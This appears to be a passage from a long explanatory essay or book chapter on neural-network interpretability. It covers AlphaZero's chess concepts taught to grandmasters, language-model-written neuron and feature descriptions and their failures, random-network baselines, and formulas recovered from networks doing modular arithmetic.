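In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, moving a bishop to e3 on White's ninth move. This follows the principles of bringing out the pieces and controlling the centre, which every player learns. AlphaZero preferred 9.Bg5. Black can attack the bishop on g5 by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. This reaches the position the grandmaster wanted, again with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is now on h6.

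On move 13 of AlphaZero's line, White lets Black take the queen in return for a knight and a bishop, giving up 9 points for 6 by the usual values. White still stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. White would be lost without that pawn, so advancing it helps White even though it seems to give Black a free move.

The move 9.Bg5 provokes a weakness that later makes a queen sacrifice work. Players have long known how to provoke weaknesses, and queen sacrifices are rare but famous, so ordinary chess vocabulary was enough to explain the move briefly once AlphaZero had found it.

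In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero played the quiet queen move 21.Qd2. The grandmaster had missed this one too, but after seeing the solution wrote that it was "a useful move" because it stops a knight from coming to e4, protects f4 and leaves the queen better placed if White later pushes a pawn to b4. The grandmaster called that pawn push "not natural". White's king is on b1, and players learn not to open the board around their king.

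These comments explain one plan, but not what it has in common with the bishop move. Schut and colleagues write that the concept seems to involve using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, often by improving where the pieces stand. They concede that this may not fully capture the concept, and that it is perhaps unclear exactly what the examples share. Their description would probably fail a prediction test, because it also fits many good moves unrelated to the concept.

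After studying the examples, the same grandmaster solved 2 of 4 puzzles on this concept, up from 0 of 4. A gain of two puzzles is weak evidence, and the positions might share nothing that a person could use. But if the gain is real, the grandmaster learned something from the examples even though nobody involved could state it in a sentence.

Players apparently did not learn 5 of the 13 concepts, since their scores on those did not rise. A score may fail to rise because the concept is too hard for people, because the later puzzles were harder than the earlier ones, or because the player was overthinking, which Schut and colleagues say could have affected the scores. Each phase had only four puzzles, so a single mistake changes the score by 25 percentage points.

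The researchers deliberately gave the players no verbal explanation of the concepts, because a bad one could have hindered learning. Their results suggest that players can learn these concepts from examples alone, but don't show whether an explanation would have helped. To test that, the researchers would have had to give some players only the examples and others the examples with their best attempt at an explanation.

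### New concepts or familiar ones with new weights

AlphaZero might simply weigh familiar concepts differently from grandmasters, rather than have concepts they lack. In *Chess, a Drosophila of Reasoning* (Science, 2018), former world champion Garry Kasparov wrote that AlphaZero "prioritizes piece activity over material" and favors positions that looked risky to him. Schut and colleagues likewise found that it emphasizes material less than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also found that the concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 is related to the named concepts of space and recapturing pieces.

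The pawn on h6 makes the simplest version of this explanation unlikely. A player who just cared less about material would sacrifice the queen whether or not the pawn had moved, and would lose if it hadn't. Different weights can explain AlphaZero's choice only if some familiar concept, perhaps king safety, already reflects how much that pawn matters. Researchers could check this by fitting a weighted sum of named concepts to AlphaZero's preferences and testing whether it picks the right moves in new prototypes. The map of related concepts shows that links exist, but not how much of the concept they leave unexplained, so it can't replace that test.

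Schut and colleagues argue that any description in natural language will make a new concept sound like old ones, because words are tied to ideas that people already have. The chess term "fork" supports their argument. Players define it as one piece attacking two others at once, which uses only older ideas, but they still find the concept worth naming. However, the argument also implies that no description, however familiar it sounds, could be evidence that a concept is old. The case for novelty then rests largely on the novelty score, and ideas that players know and avoid could also score as novel.

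The researchers' claim doesn't require the concepts to be wholly new. They use "superhuman knowledge" to mean both knowledge that people don't have and new ways of reasoning with knowledge that they do. This difference matters for language because, if AlphaZero combines familiar ingredients in an unfamiliar way, people can name each ingredient but will find it hard to say when the combination works. The published puzzles fit this account better than the idea that a concept contains nothing players would recognise. A grandmaster needed no new vocabulary to follow either plan, but did not find either one unaided.

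### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have learned from programs for years, on a much larger scale than four grandmasters with a few dozen puzzles each. Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They used a superhuman program to judge each move, comparing the chance of winning after the player's choice with the chance after the program's choice. Players began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that had not occurred in earlier games, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

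Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore. If so, people gained from machine play without anyone first identifying a direction in a network or describing a concept. They could study the programs' games and try the ideas themselves.

Unlike the chess study, this evidence comes from a very large sample, but it shows only that play improved after the programs arrived. Players may have improved partly by memorising. Someone who memorises the openings a program plays most often will score well when a similar program rates the moves, even without understanding why they are good. A use test should therefore involve new cases, as the grandmasters' final puzzles did, though there were few of them.

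### Teaching outside games

Scientists increasingly face a similar problem with networks that predict physical systems. Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, asks what happens if AI gives physicists answers that they can't understand. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins on the same question. Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

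Been Kim, one of the researchers behind the chess study, wants to teach people at least some of what networks have learned, and has looked for methods in research on teaching. Kim told Huckins that the work feels urgent because of her young children. She wants them to become experts in something and to keep the satisfaction of understanding it deeply.

According to Newsroom America, Huckins doubts that the chess method will work everywhere, because science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A puzzle is self-contained, has a definite answer and takes a person minutes or hours to attempt. Some scientific tasks come close. For example, ophthalmologists learned to tell male from female eyes in photographs, and each photograph has a definite answer. In much of physics, a physicist could practise on any number of a network's predictions and become good at guessing them, but still have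 no theory.

Huckins also points out that scientists would probably be dissatisfied with a method they couldn't fully explain to their peers. A grandmaster can win with a move that nobody can explain, but a physicist has to give reasons that others can check. In physics, a concept that people can learn only from examples would therefore be of limited use until somebody found words or equations for it.

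Krenn thinks that new tools, possibly themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage. People would then have to understand both what each piece does and how the pieces fit together. The second was harder in the chess study, where the grandmaster could explain the plan behind 21.Qd2 step by step, but nobody could say exactly what made it an example of the same concept as 9.Bg5.

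## Descriptions of neurons and features written by language models

In the chess study, experts looked at a few positions and tried to say what they had in common. Describing a language model this way means doing the same for every unit, and even an old model has hundreds of thousands. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave this task to another language model, much as MILAN had captioned units in image networks. They had GPT-4 describe every unit of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and then grade its own descriptions. OpenAI, where they worked, released the descriptions and scores, and called the descriptions imperfect.

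### Scoring a description by simulation

The method uses a language model twice. The first time, it acts as an explainer. It receives passages that activate the unit strongly, with the unit's value beside each token, and writes a short account of what the unit responds to. The second time, it acts as a simulator. It receives only that description and a passage, and predicts the unit's value at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted values s and the true values a:

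r = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) ÷ √(Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

where s̄ and ā are the averages and Σ means adding up over all tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the unit, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Suppose a unit has the value 10 at the word "rain" and 0 everywhere else, but the explainer describes it as "words about weather". For "The rain ruined our picnic", the simulator predicts 10 at "rain" and 0 at the other four words, which gives a correlation of 1. For "Snow and wind followed rain", it predicts 10 at "Snow", "wind" and "rain", and the correlation falls to about 0.41. Over both sentences together, it is about 0.61. The description is too broad, but this lowers the score only if the test text mentions other kinds of weather.

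OpenAI's announcement, which AI Singapore reposted in 2024, acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than those people wrote. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 units, or one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and used them to revise its description, and when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, so some of the low scores were due to the explaining model. Scores also rose when the researchers trained the model under study with a different activation function (the rule that turns a unit's weighted inputs into its value), so a network's design affects how well words can describe its units.

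A description that is only roughly right can still score well on correlation. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treated each of GPT-4's descriptions as a claim that the unit fires on all texts about some concept and on no others. A text that fits the description but leaves the unit inactive, as "snow" does in the example, is a false alarm. A text that activates the unit without fitting the description is a miss. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates.

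Huang and colleagues also intervened on the units to test whether the model used them to handle the concepts in their descriptions, and found little or no evidence that it did. The descriptions may have been wrong, or a single unit may rarely matter much when others carry similar information. They ended by questioning whether single units are the right thing to describe and whether natural language is a good medium for the descriptions. English often leaves the boundaries of a concept vague. For example, "words about weather" doesn't settle whether "umbrella" counts, so two careful readers could disagree about whether a unit's response to "umbrella" fits the description.

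### Features and the tests for them

A few weeks later, the sparse autoencoders of Bricken and colleagues gave researchers features to describe instead of single units, and many more of them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with one language model or $8,500 with a better one, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The group found the descriptions similar to those that people wrote.

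Researchers also developed cheaper or more varied tests than simulation. Feldhus and Kopf list more than a dozen measures in use by 2025, of which these are typical:

| Test | What the reader of the description does | Errors it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts the value at every token | errors on kinds of text not in the test |
| Detection | says whether a passage activates the feature | the wrong word within the right passage |
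| Fuzzing | says whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate the feature | activity in unrelated passages |
| Steering | checks whether the output changes as described when researchers strengthen the feature | inputs that activate the feature unexpectedly |
| Human rating | judges how well the description fits some examples | anything the examples leave out |

Tigges and colleagues returned to single units in November 2026 with two more demanding tests. First, they switched off a unit in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, which made the model's predictions worse. They then put back values that another model had predicted from the unit's description. When the unit was strongly active, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Second, they had a language model write new text from the descriptions, and this text activated the units more strongly than anything in a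 collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that activates the units, but the units may also respond to things the descriptions leave out.

### Twenty-six letters and 36 autoencoders

Researchers need a concept with clear boundaries to count false alarms and misses exactly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used the first letter of a word in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026). They took every token made up only of English letters, with or without a leading space, from the vocabulary of Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, which gave them 168,964 tokens. They put two lines of examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", before each token and recorded the model's activation. A linear probe identified the first letter from the activation with 95.8% accuracy.

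They then looked for the letters in 36 sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the same model, which gave 936 pairs of autoencoder and letter. For each pair, they considered the features active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. They counted this feature as a match if at least 70% of the tokens that activated it began with the letter.

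Only 5% of the pairings had a match. In 55%, the feature was active on nearly all of the tokens that begin with the letter (a median of 97%), but it was active on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. By those figures, only about 36% of the tokens that activate the feature begin with the letter. In most of the remaining pairings, the feature also covered another letter. The share of matches was still 5% when Zhang and colleagues chose whichever feature fitted the letter best, so the way of choosing the feature didn't explain the low share.

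The extra tokens tended to have the letter in second place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the features represent roughly "the letter near the start". This description is simple but also inexact. The feature for b also responds to "getBean" and "listBox", where the B is the fourth or fifth letter but starts a new word within a name used in code. It mostly doesn't respond to Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", probably because Gemma represents their first letter only weakly.

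### How a good score can hide a poor fit

Zhang and colleagues also had a language model write the descriptions. Claude Haiku 5.5 saw 30 tokens that activated a feature and 30 that didn't, and wrote a rule of at most 20 words. It then used the rule alone to pick out tokens it had not seen. They scored the result with F1, which combines precision (the share of the chosen tokens that really activate the feature) and recall (the share of the activating tokens that the rule chose):

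F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The rule for the b feature scored 0.93 on a sample of new tokens but only 0.55 on the whole test vocabulary.

The gap comes from how researchers usually build such samples. Most features are inactive on most tokens, so a random sample would contain very few active cases. Researchers instead include a fixed number of active and inactive tokens, and a rule that is too broad can still score well on such a sample. Suppose a vocabulary has 31,000 tokens and a feature is active on 1,000 of them. A rule correctly accepts 90% of the active tokens and wrongly accepts 5% of the inactive ones. In a sample of 100 active and 100 inactive tokens, it accepts 90 active tokens and 5 inactive ones, for an F1 of 0.92. In the whole vocabulary, it accepts 900 active tokens and 1,500 inactive ones, and F1 falls to 0.53 because most of the tokens it accepts are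 inactive.

For the features that were broader than their letters, Zhang and colleagues compared Haiku's rules with four simple descriptions, including "the letter is among the first two letters". Haiku's rules and the four descriptions all scored between 0.55 and 0.65 on the whole vocabulary. Haiku did no better on ordinary features. It found a rule for 79% of a random selection, but only 26% passed a test on new tokens, even though that test used the easier kind of sample.

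These results leave open whether the features can be described in words. Haiku could use only 20 words and saw only 60 examples. A longer rule that mentioned programming labels and made an exception for Indonesian verbs might fit the b feature much better, though it would be strange to call that rule a concept.

The mismatch may also come more from the autoencoders than from Gemma. The probe identified the first letter almost perfectly, so the activations contain a direction close to the human concept, but the autoencoders failed to isolate it. The features they found depended heavily on their settings. In the largest autoencoders of one type, when 40 features could be active at once, the main feature for a letter was often inactive while narrower features responded to the letter's tokens. When 640 could be active, the main feature responded to at least half of the tokens of about nine letters.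 A feature's description therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of autoencoder.

### Coffee and coffins

The letters are an artificial case, but similar errors occur in descriptions that researchers can look up and use. Ronge and colleagues examined features of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with descriptions written by the language model o4-mini. It described one feature as "references to coffee", but the feature was active on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop" because it responds to the token "coff".

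They confirmed this by suppressing the feature while the model continued a sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the". Normally the model wrote "coffin", but with the feature suppressed it wrote "casket" instead. Anyone who trusted the description and suppressed the feature to stop a model from discussing coffee would also have changed how it wrote about funerals. Similarly, a feature described as "Morocco" responded to other words containing "mor", and one described as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also responded to a photographer's exposure settings.

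Other descriptions matched the features' behaviour. A different coffee feature, from a layer nearer the middle of the network, responded to "espresso" and to coffee in German and Japanese text. When the researchers strengthened it, the model's answer about its favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. A feature for regret and mourning, and another for phrases like "would have", also behaved as described. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so the results don't show how common the errors are.

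"Words containing coff" is as short as "references to coffee" and fits much better. The describing model caused the error, probably because the token nearly always belonged to "coffee" in the examples it was given and it produced the likeliest meaning. Researchers could find such errors by testing words that look alike but mean different things, much as GPT-4's descriptions improved when it was used to look for counterexamples.

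### Random networks have describable features too

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with methods that were standard at the time. Some parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to human emotions. The researchers had tested so many parts that a few passed the test by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

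*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem in a form that is harder to fix. In its example, researchers gave BERT, a language model from 2018, random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and fitted a probe to predict whether each review was positive. The probe did better than chance, although the network had learned nothing. A random network still mixes its inputs in a fixed way, so its activations for "wonderful" differ from those for "dreadful", and a probe can use the difference.

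Sparse autoencoders can also find features that look interpretable in random networks. If one of these features responds to the token "coff" and a language model describes it that way, the description is correct and would pass a detection test. But the network hasn't learned a concept. It doesn't use the feature for anything, and the feature reflects patterns that were already in the text. So a prediction test can show that a description fits a feature, but not that the network learned what it describes.

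*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating every analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and counting only the difference as a finding. The studies of AlphaZero and of the Go network that imitated human players made similar comparisons. For probes, the paper reports that the comparison eliminates some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller. This is still a low standard, since an explanation can do better than it would on a random network and be wrong. Several incompatible explanations may also fit the same behaviour equally well. The paper recommends restricting the kinds of explanation researchers accept if this happens because many different probes or features fit the data, and using more targeted interventions if it happens because several pathways in the network could each produce the behaviour.

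### Does having one job mean having a name?

Cammarata, who had the original idea of using GPT-4 to describe units, recalls that about 1.7% of them were interpretable by the 2023 project's most generous measure. In the October 2026 essay, Cammarata reported that about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

The models and tools improved a great deal in between, but the two figures also measure different things. The 2023 project scored predictions, while the later figure comes from preliminary audits of what each unit is for. Cammarata warns that the later figure depends on how much weak activity the auditor counts. For example, one unit responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Zhang and colleagues counted a feature as active whenever its value was above zero, and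 by that standard "the *Titanic*" would be a poor description of this unit.

Ignoring weak activity is reasonable if it has little effect on the network's output. In the model Tigges and colleagues studied, setting the weakest 92.2% of unit values to zero at each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. But inneratom-ai applied the same limit on the increase in loss to other models and found that Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5% of their units (in the largest model) and 37.9% (in the smallest). Descriptions that cover only the strongest 8% of activity would leave out much of what those models use.

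Other researchers are skeptical of the essay. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford, who worked on the 2023 study of false alarms and misses, considers it little more than a hunch. It also quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work internally. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, because someone might know what nearly every unit mainly does and still have little idea how hundreds of thousands of them work together to produce a sentence.

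Even if most units do have a single function, that function may not have a name. The unit that adds "John" after clues about a password-cracking program or a Gospel is easy to name, but Shone and Dunlap point out that its automatically written description never mentions John. The model that wrote the description was given only what activates the unit, while the name comes from the unit's effect on the output. Giving the model both kinds of information could improve many descriptions that now seem poor.

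Describing other units takes a phrase or a short history. Cammarata describes a unit that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection between the first and last is hard to guess without the middle step, but one sentence explains it. Cammarata also now thinks that the InceptionV1 unit for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. If so, the best-known example of a unit with no single description does have one, which the original team missed.

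That example favours Cammarata's view, but it also shows a limit of the audits. An auditor can conclude that a unit has one job only after recognising what its cases have in common. If a unit tracked a machine-only concept, its cases would look unrelated, and the auditor would record several jobs or none. The auditor might also settle for a familiar concept that covers most of the cases, as o4-mini did with coffee. So even if these audits find many units that people understand, they can't show that machine-only concepts are rare.

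Rough descriptions can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose units partly by their automatic descriptions and used those units to detect harmful text. The units generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Some concepts may also not belong to any single unit or feature. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of features that were active together far more often than chance and studied the tokens that activated both. In one pair, one feature responded to forms of the word "add" and the other to verbs of sorting and arranging. The tokens they shared were verbs for adding, inserting, attaching, removing or deleting, a clear concept that neither description would have suggested. A short rule described the shared tokens well for 31% of the pairs. Haiku found no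 pattern for six pairs, even where the two features were active together 18 times as often as chance.

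## Examples, programs and formulas in place of sentences

A short English rule often fits a feature badly, but researchers can report what a unit or feature does in other ways. The simplest is to show people the inputs that activate it, as the chess researchers did when they gave grandmasters puzzles without explanation. Researchers can also write a rule in a stricter language than English, recover a short program from the network, or fit a formula to its activations.

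### Showing people the examples

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much people learn from examples alone. The experiment used InceptionV1, the network with the dog head detector. On each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more.

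The ten participants were right 92% of the time when the examples were real photographs and 82% of the time with synthetic images of the kind that Olah and colleagues generated for that detector. Without examples, participants were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, people who knew image networks well did no better than people who didn't. Having several examples mattered more. People who saw only one strongly activating picture scored 73% if it was a photograph and 65% if it was synthetic.

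Larger networks might be easier to understand this way, because having more units reduces the need to represent several concepts with each one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested that idea on 767 units from nine image networks, with more than 1,900 people recruited online. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and some had learned from 400 million pictures instead of about 1 million. When the examples were photographs, people scored about 80% on every network. No network was easier to understand than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old by then, and the newest designs seemed slightly harder.

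Even the 80% overstates how well the examples helped people predict a unit's activity, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of that activity. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile, so that about 1% of photographs activated the unit more. Scores dropped sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

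The harder test would be unfair if a unit's weaker activity had a different cause from its strongest activity. The researchers looked for a separate cluster of very high values and found that the values tapered off smoothly instead. That makes a different cause less likely, but a mixture like that of the *Titanic* unit can also produce a smooth curve.

Collecting examples takes little work, since a computer only has to run the network on a set of pictures, but testing them on people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing examples for the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000.

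### Why the strongest examples can mislead

A set of examples always fits more than one concept. Nine photographs of dogs on lawns could illustrate dogs, lawns, or animals outdoors, much as "tove" could mean pencil or wood. More examples help only if they differ in ways that rule out some of these concepts, and examples from a single source may not.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes how the examples that activate a unit most strongly misled people studying a language model. These examples often seemed to share one simple concept, but when researchers took them from another collection of text, the same unit seemed to represent something else. Unit 221 looked different in three collections, and units showed 2.5 patterns on average. Directions, which are weighted combinations of units, had the same problem, so researchers can't avoid it by studying them instead.

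The paper traces the illusion partly to how BERT's activations are arranged and partly to the narrowness of ordinary text collections. To see the effect of narrowness, suppose a unit's value is the amount of history in a sentence plus the amount of praise, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Encyclopaedia sentences vary a lot in history but never score above 1 for praise, while product reviews vary a lot in praise but never score above 1 for history. The top encyclopaedia sentences are then all about history, and the top reviews are all full of praise. A researcher with only one of these collections would confidently but wrongly conclude that the unit measures only history or only praise. Speeches in honour of war veterans could score close to 20 and reveal the mistake, but someone would have to think of including them.

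### Adding numbers on a dial

A formula can rule out such alternatives because it gives a value for every input, not just for the examples shown. In the best-known case, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised these first and only much later began to get the other pairs right.

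The network doesn't add the way people do. It places the numbers around a circle, like the marks on a dial, and adds their angles. The method is easier to follow on a dial with 12 marks, numbered 0 to 11, where each step is 30°. To add 7 and 8, start with their angles, A = 210° and B = 240°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it needs two identities from trigonometry to combine them:

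cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

The cosine and sine of 210° are about −0.87 and −0.5, and those of 240° are about −0.5 and −0.87. The first line gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is mark 3. This is correct, because 7 + 8 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's mark and the result. Mark 3 scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 come close at 0.87, and with 113 marks the neighbours would score 0.998. A second dial, with steps of 150° instead of 30°, widens the gap. On that dial, mark 3 scores 1 again, while marks 2 and 4 score −0.87. When the scores from both dials are added, mark 3 totals 2 and the best wrong answers, marks 1 and 5, total only 1.

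The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five dials. For inputs a and b, its score for each possible answer c is approximately

score(c) = sum over k of αₖ × cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

where k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and each αₖ is a fitted weight. This formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. The missing 5% seems to have been of no use to the network, because its loss on new pairs fell to about a fifth when the researchers replaced its scores with the formula's.

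Of the network's 512 units, 433 closely followed simple formulas that each involve one dial. Replacing those units' values with the formulas' outputs raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five dials from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the dials lowered it. Few English descriptions of units have been put through a reconstruction test this strict.

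English can express the same formula. For the first dial, a pointer turns by 14/113 of a full turn for every 1 in a and in b, then turns back by the same amount for every 1 in c, and the result is how far to the right it ends up. The formula repeats this with four other fractions, multiplies each of the five results by its own weight, and adds them up. This description is accurate, but using it to calculate how far ahead the right answer is would be tedious. "It adds angles on a circle" is much easier to remember, but leaves out which dials the network uses and why it needs several.

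### When the formula seems to be missing

Earlier researchers had found no such short formula for multiplication modulo 113. Their networks seemed to use every possible dial. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order.

The right order comes from powers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, which covers every number from 1 to 6. In this list, 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, so their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 − 7 = 5. Multiplying numbers becomes adding their positions on the list, which a network can do with dials. When Nguyen arranged the numbers from 1 to 112 by their powers, four dials stood out and 496 of the 512 units mostly followed a single dial, compared with none in the usual order.

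So a formula may be missing only because nobody has tried the right terms, and the same is true of a missing label in an image network. Even after that success, Nguyen had not worked out how a slightly larger network raises one number to the power of another modulo 41, which it does perfectly.

A formula may also apply to only one network. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), networks can learn different mechanisms for modular addition when the training settings change. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a very different kind of network, which generates a picture of the answer. This holds at least when each number always has the same picture.

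### Circles in language models

Language models also arrange some concepts in circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found the days of the week in calendar order around a circle in Mistral, and the months around one in Llama. It tested the models on questions such as which day is two days after Monday. They may answer by moving around the circle, as the small networks do, but having a circle isn't enough, since GPT-2 has the circles too and can't answer the questions.

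Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, is asked what month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they took part of the activation from the middle of the network as it processed "6+8=" and copied it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from the question about August into an addition problem tended to produce 14.

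The model still adds with dials, but these suit decimal numbers, making a full turn every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. It uses the same dials for questions about months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. For a sum of 14, the dial for 2 shows that the number is even, and the dial for 10 shows that it ends in 4. In one layer, 28 units, about 0.2% of the units there, perform most of this computation. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other units in that layer cut it only to 86%.

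By 2026, this was about as far as such formulas had got with large models. They describe one step in how one model answers one type of question, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. Nanda and colleagues had warned that even their tiny network took a lot of manual analysis.

A formula can also imply too much. Giving each weekday an angle on a circle suggests that the angles in between mean something, perhaps late Monday or uncertainty between Monday and Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) seemed to support this, since moving an activation along the curve between two days changed the model's answers smoothly. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found such smooth changes only close to the model's output. When they moved the activation in an early layer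 of Llama-3.1-8B, the later effects changed little near each day and jumped quickly in between.

They then looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were at least 44° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the train time that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size off the circle changed it by one or two hours. Expressions of doubt between two days mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, and hardly at all from one day towards the other.

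The plain English description "seven separate days, arranged in a ring" is therefore better than the formula for a circle. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are separate to begin with, and that a continuous property such as colour might give a different result.

### Stricter languages and recovered programs

Some languages fall between English and mathematics and are designed to be unambiguous. One example is regular expressions, the compact patterns programmers use to find text. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust et al., 2025) extends the idea to the features of language models. Its patterns combine building blocks that can stand for an exact string of characters, a word in its various forms, or anything related to a topic. Further symbols specify how to combine the blocks or in what context they apply.

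These patterns would have been useful for the feature that o4-mini described as "references to coffee". Whoever writes a pattern has to choose between the string "coff" and the topic of coffee, and a computer can immediately check the string against "coffin". Boggust and colleagues found the patterns about as accurate as English descriptions, but shorter and more consistent. They could also use the length of the patterns to compare how complicated features are in different layers. Some of the vagueness of English remains, though, because a block for a topic has no sharper boundary than the English word for it.

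A stricter language also doesn't ensure that the writer has anything to express. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify pictures and explain their answers in either English or formal logic. The explanations were about the pictures, not about units. Another model rated how well they covered what was visible on a scale from 1 to 5, and the English ones averaged 3.62 and the logical ones 2.31. Accuracy was 93.8% when the models gave no explanation and 90.1% when they explained in logic, but one model accounts for more than four-fifths of that drop, and another did slightly better with logic.

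Researchers can sometimes replace an entire network with a program if the network is small enough. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud and colleagues (2024) did this for networks that read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running record in their activations. In a typical task, the network adds two binary numbers by reading the digits from right to left, and it only needs to store whether to carry a 1.

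Their method first looks for a pattern in the activations. If the running record always lies close to one of two points, the method labels one point 0 and the other 1. It then lists how the record and the output change with each possible input, and searches for a short rule that reproduces the list. For binary addition, the rule is to add the two digits and the carry, write down 1 if the total is odd and 0 if even, and carry 1 if the total is 2 or more. The method writes this rule as a few lines of Python code.

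Michaud and colleagues tried the method on 62 tasks that such networks can learn, and recovered a working program for 32 of them. GPT-4, which could draw on all the code in its training data, wrote working programs for 30, but failed on 13 of the 32 that the method solved. So the method doesn't depend on people having written a similar program before. But it failed on nearly half of these networks, even though each had only one simple task, and a language model has to keep track of far more.

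### Fitting formulas in physics

Physicists search for formulas in a similar way. A program tries many combinations of variables and operations and favors those that are accurate and short. Suppose a network predicts a force of 12 at distance 1, 3 at distance 2 and 1.33 at distance 3. Many complicated formulas could fit these numbers, but 12 ÷ r², where r is the distance, also fits them and is very short.

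In 2022 Lemos and colleagues used this approach on a network trained on thirty years of movements of the Sun, the planets and their major moons. They recovered the formula for Newton's law of gravity without giving the network the masses of these bodies. However, they had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that physics works the same in every place and direction, so the network only had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance.

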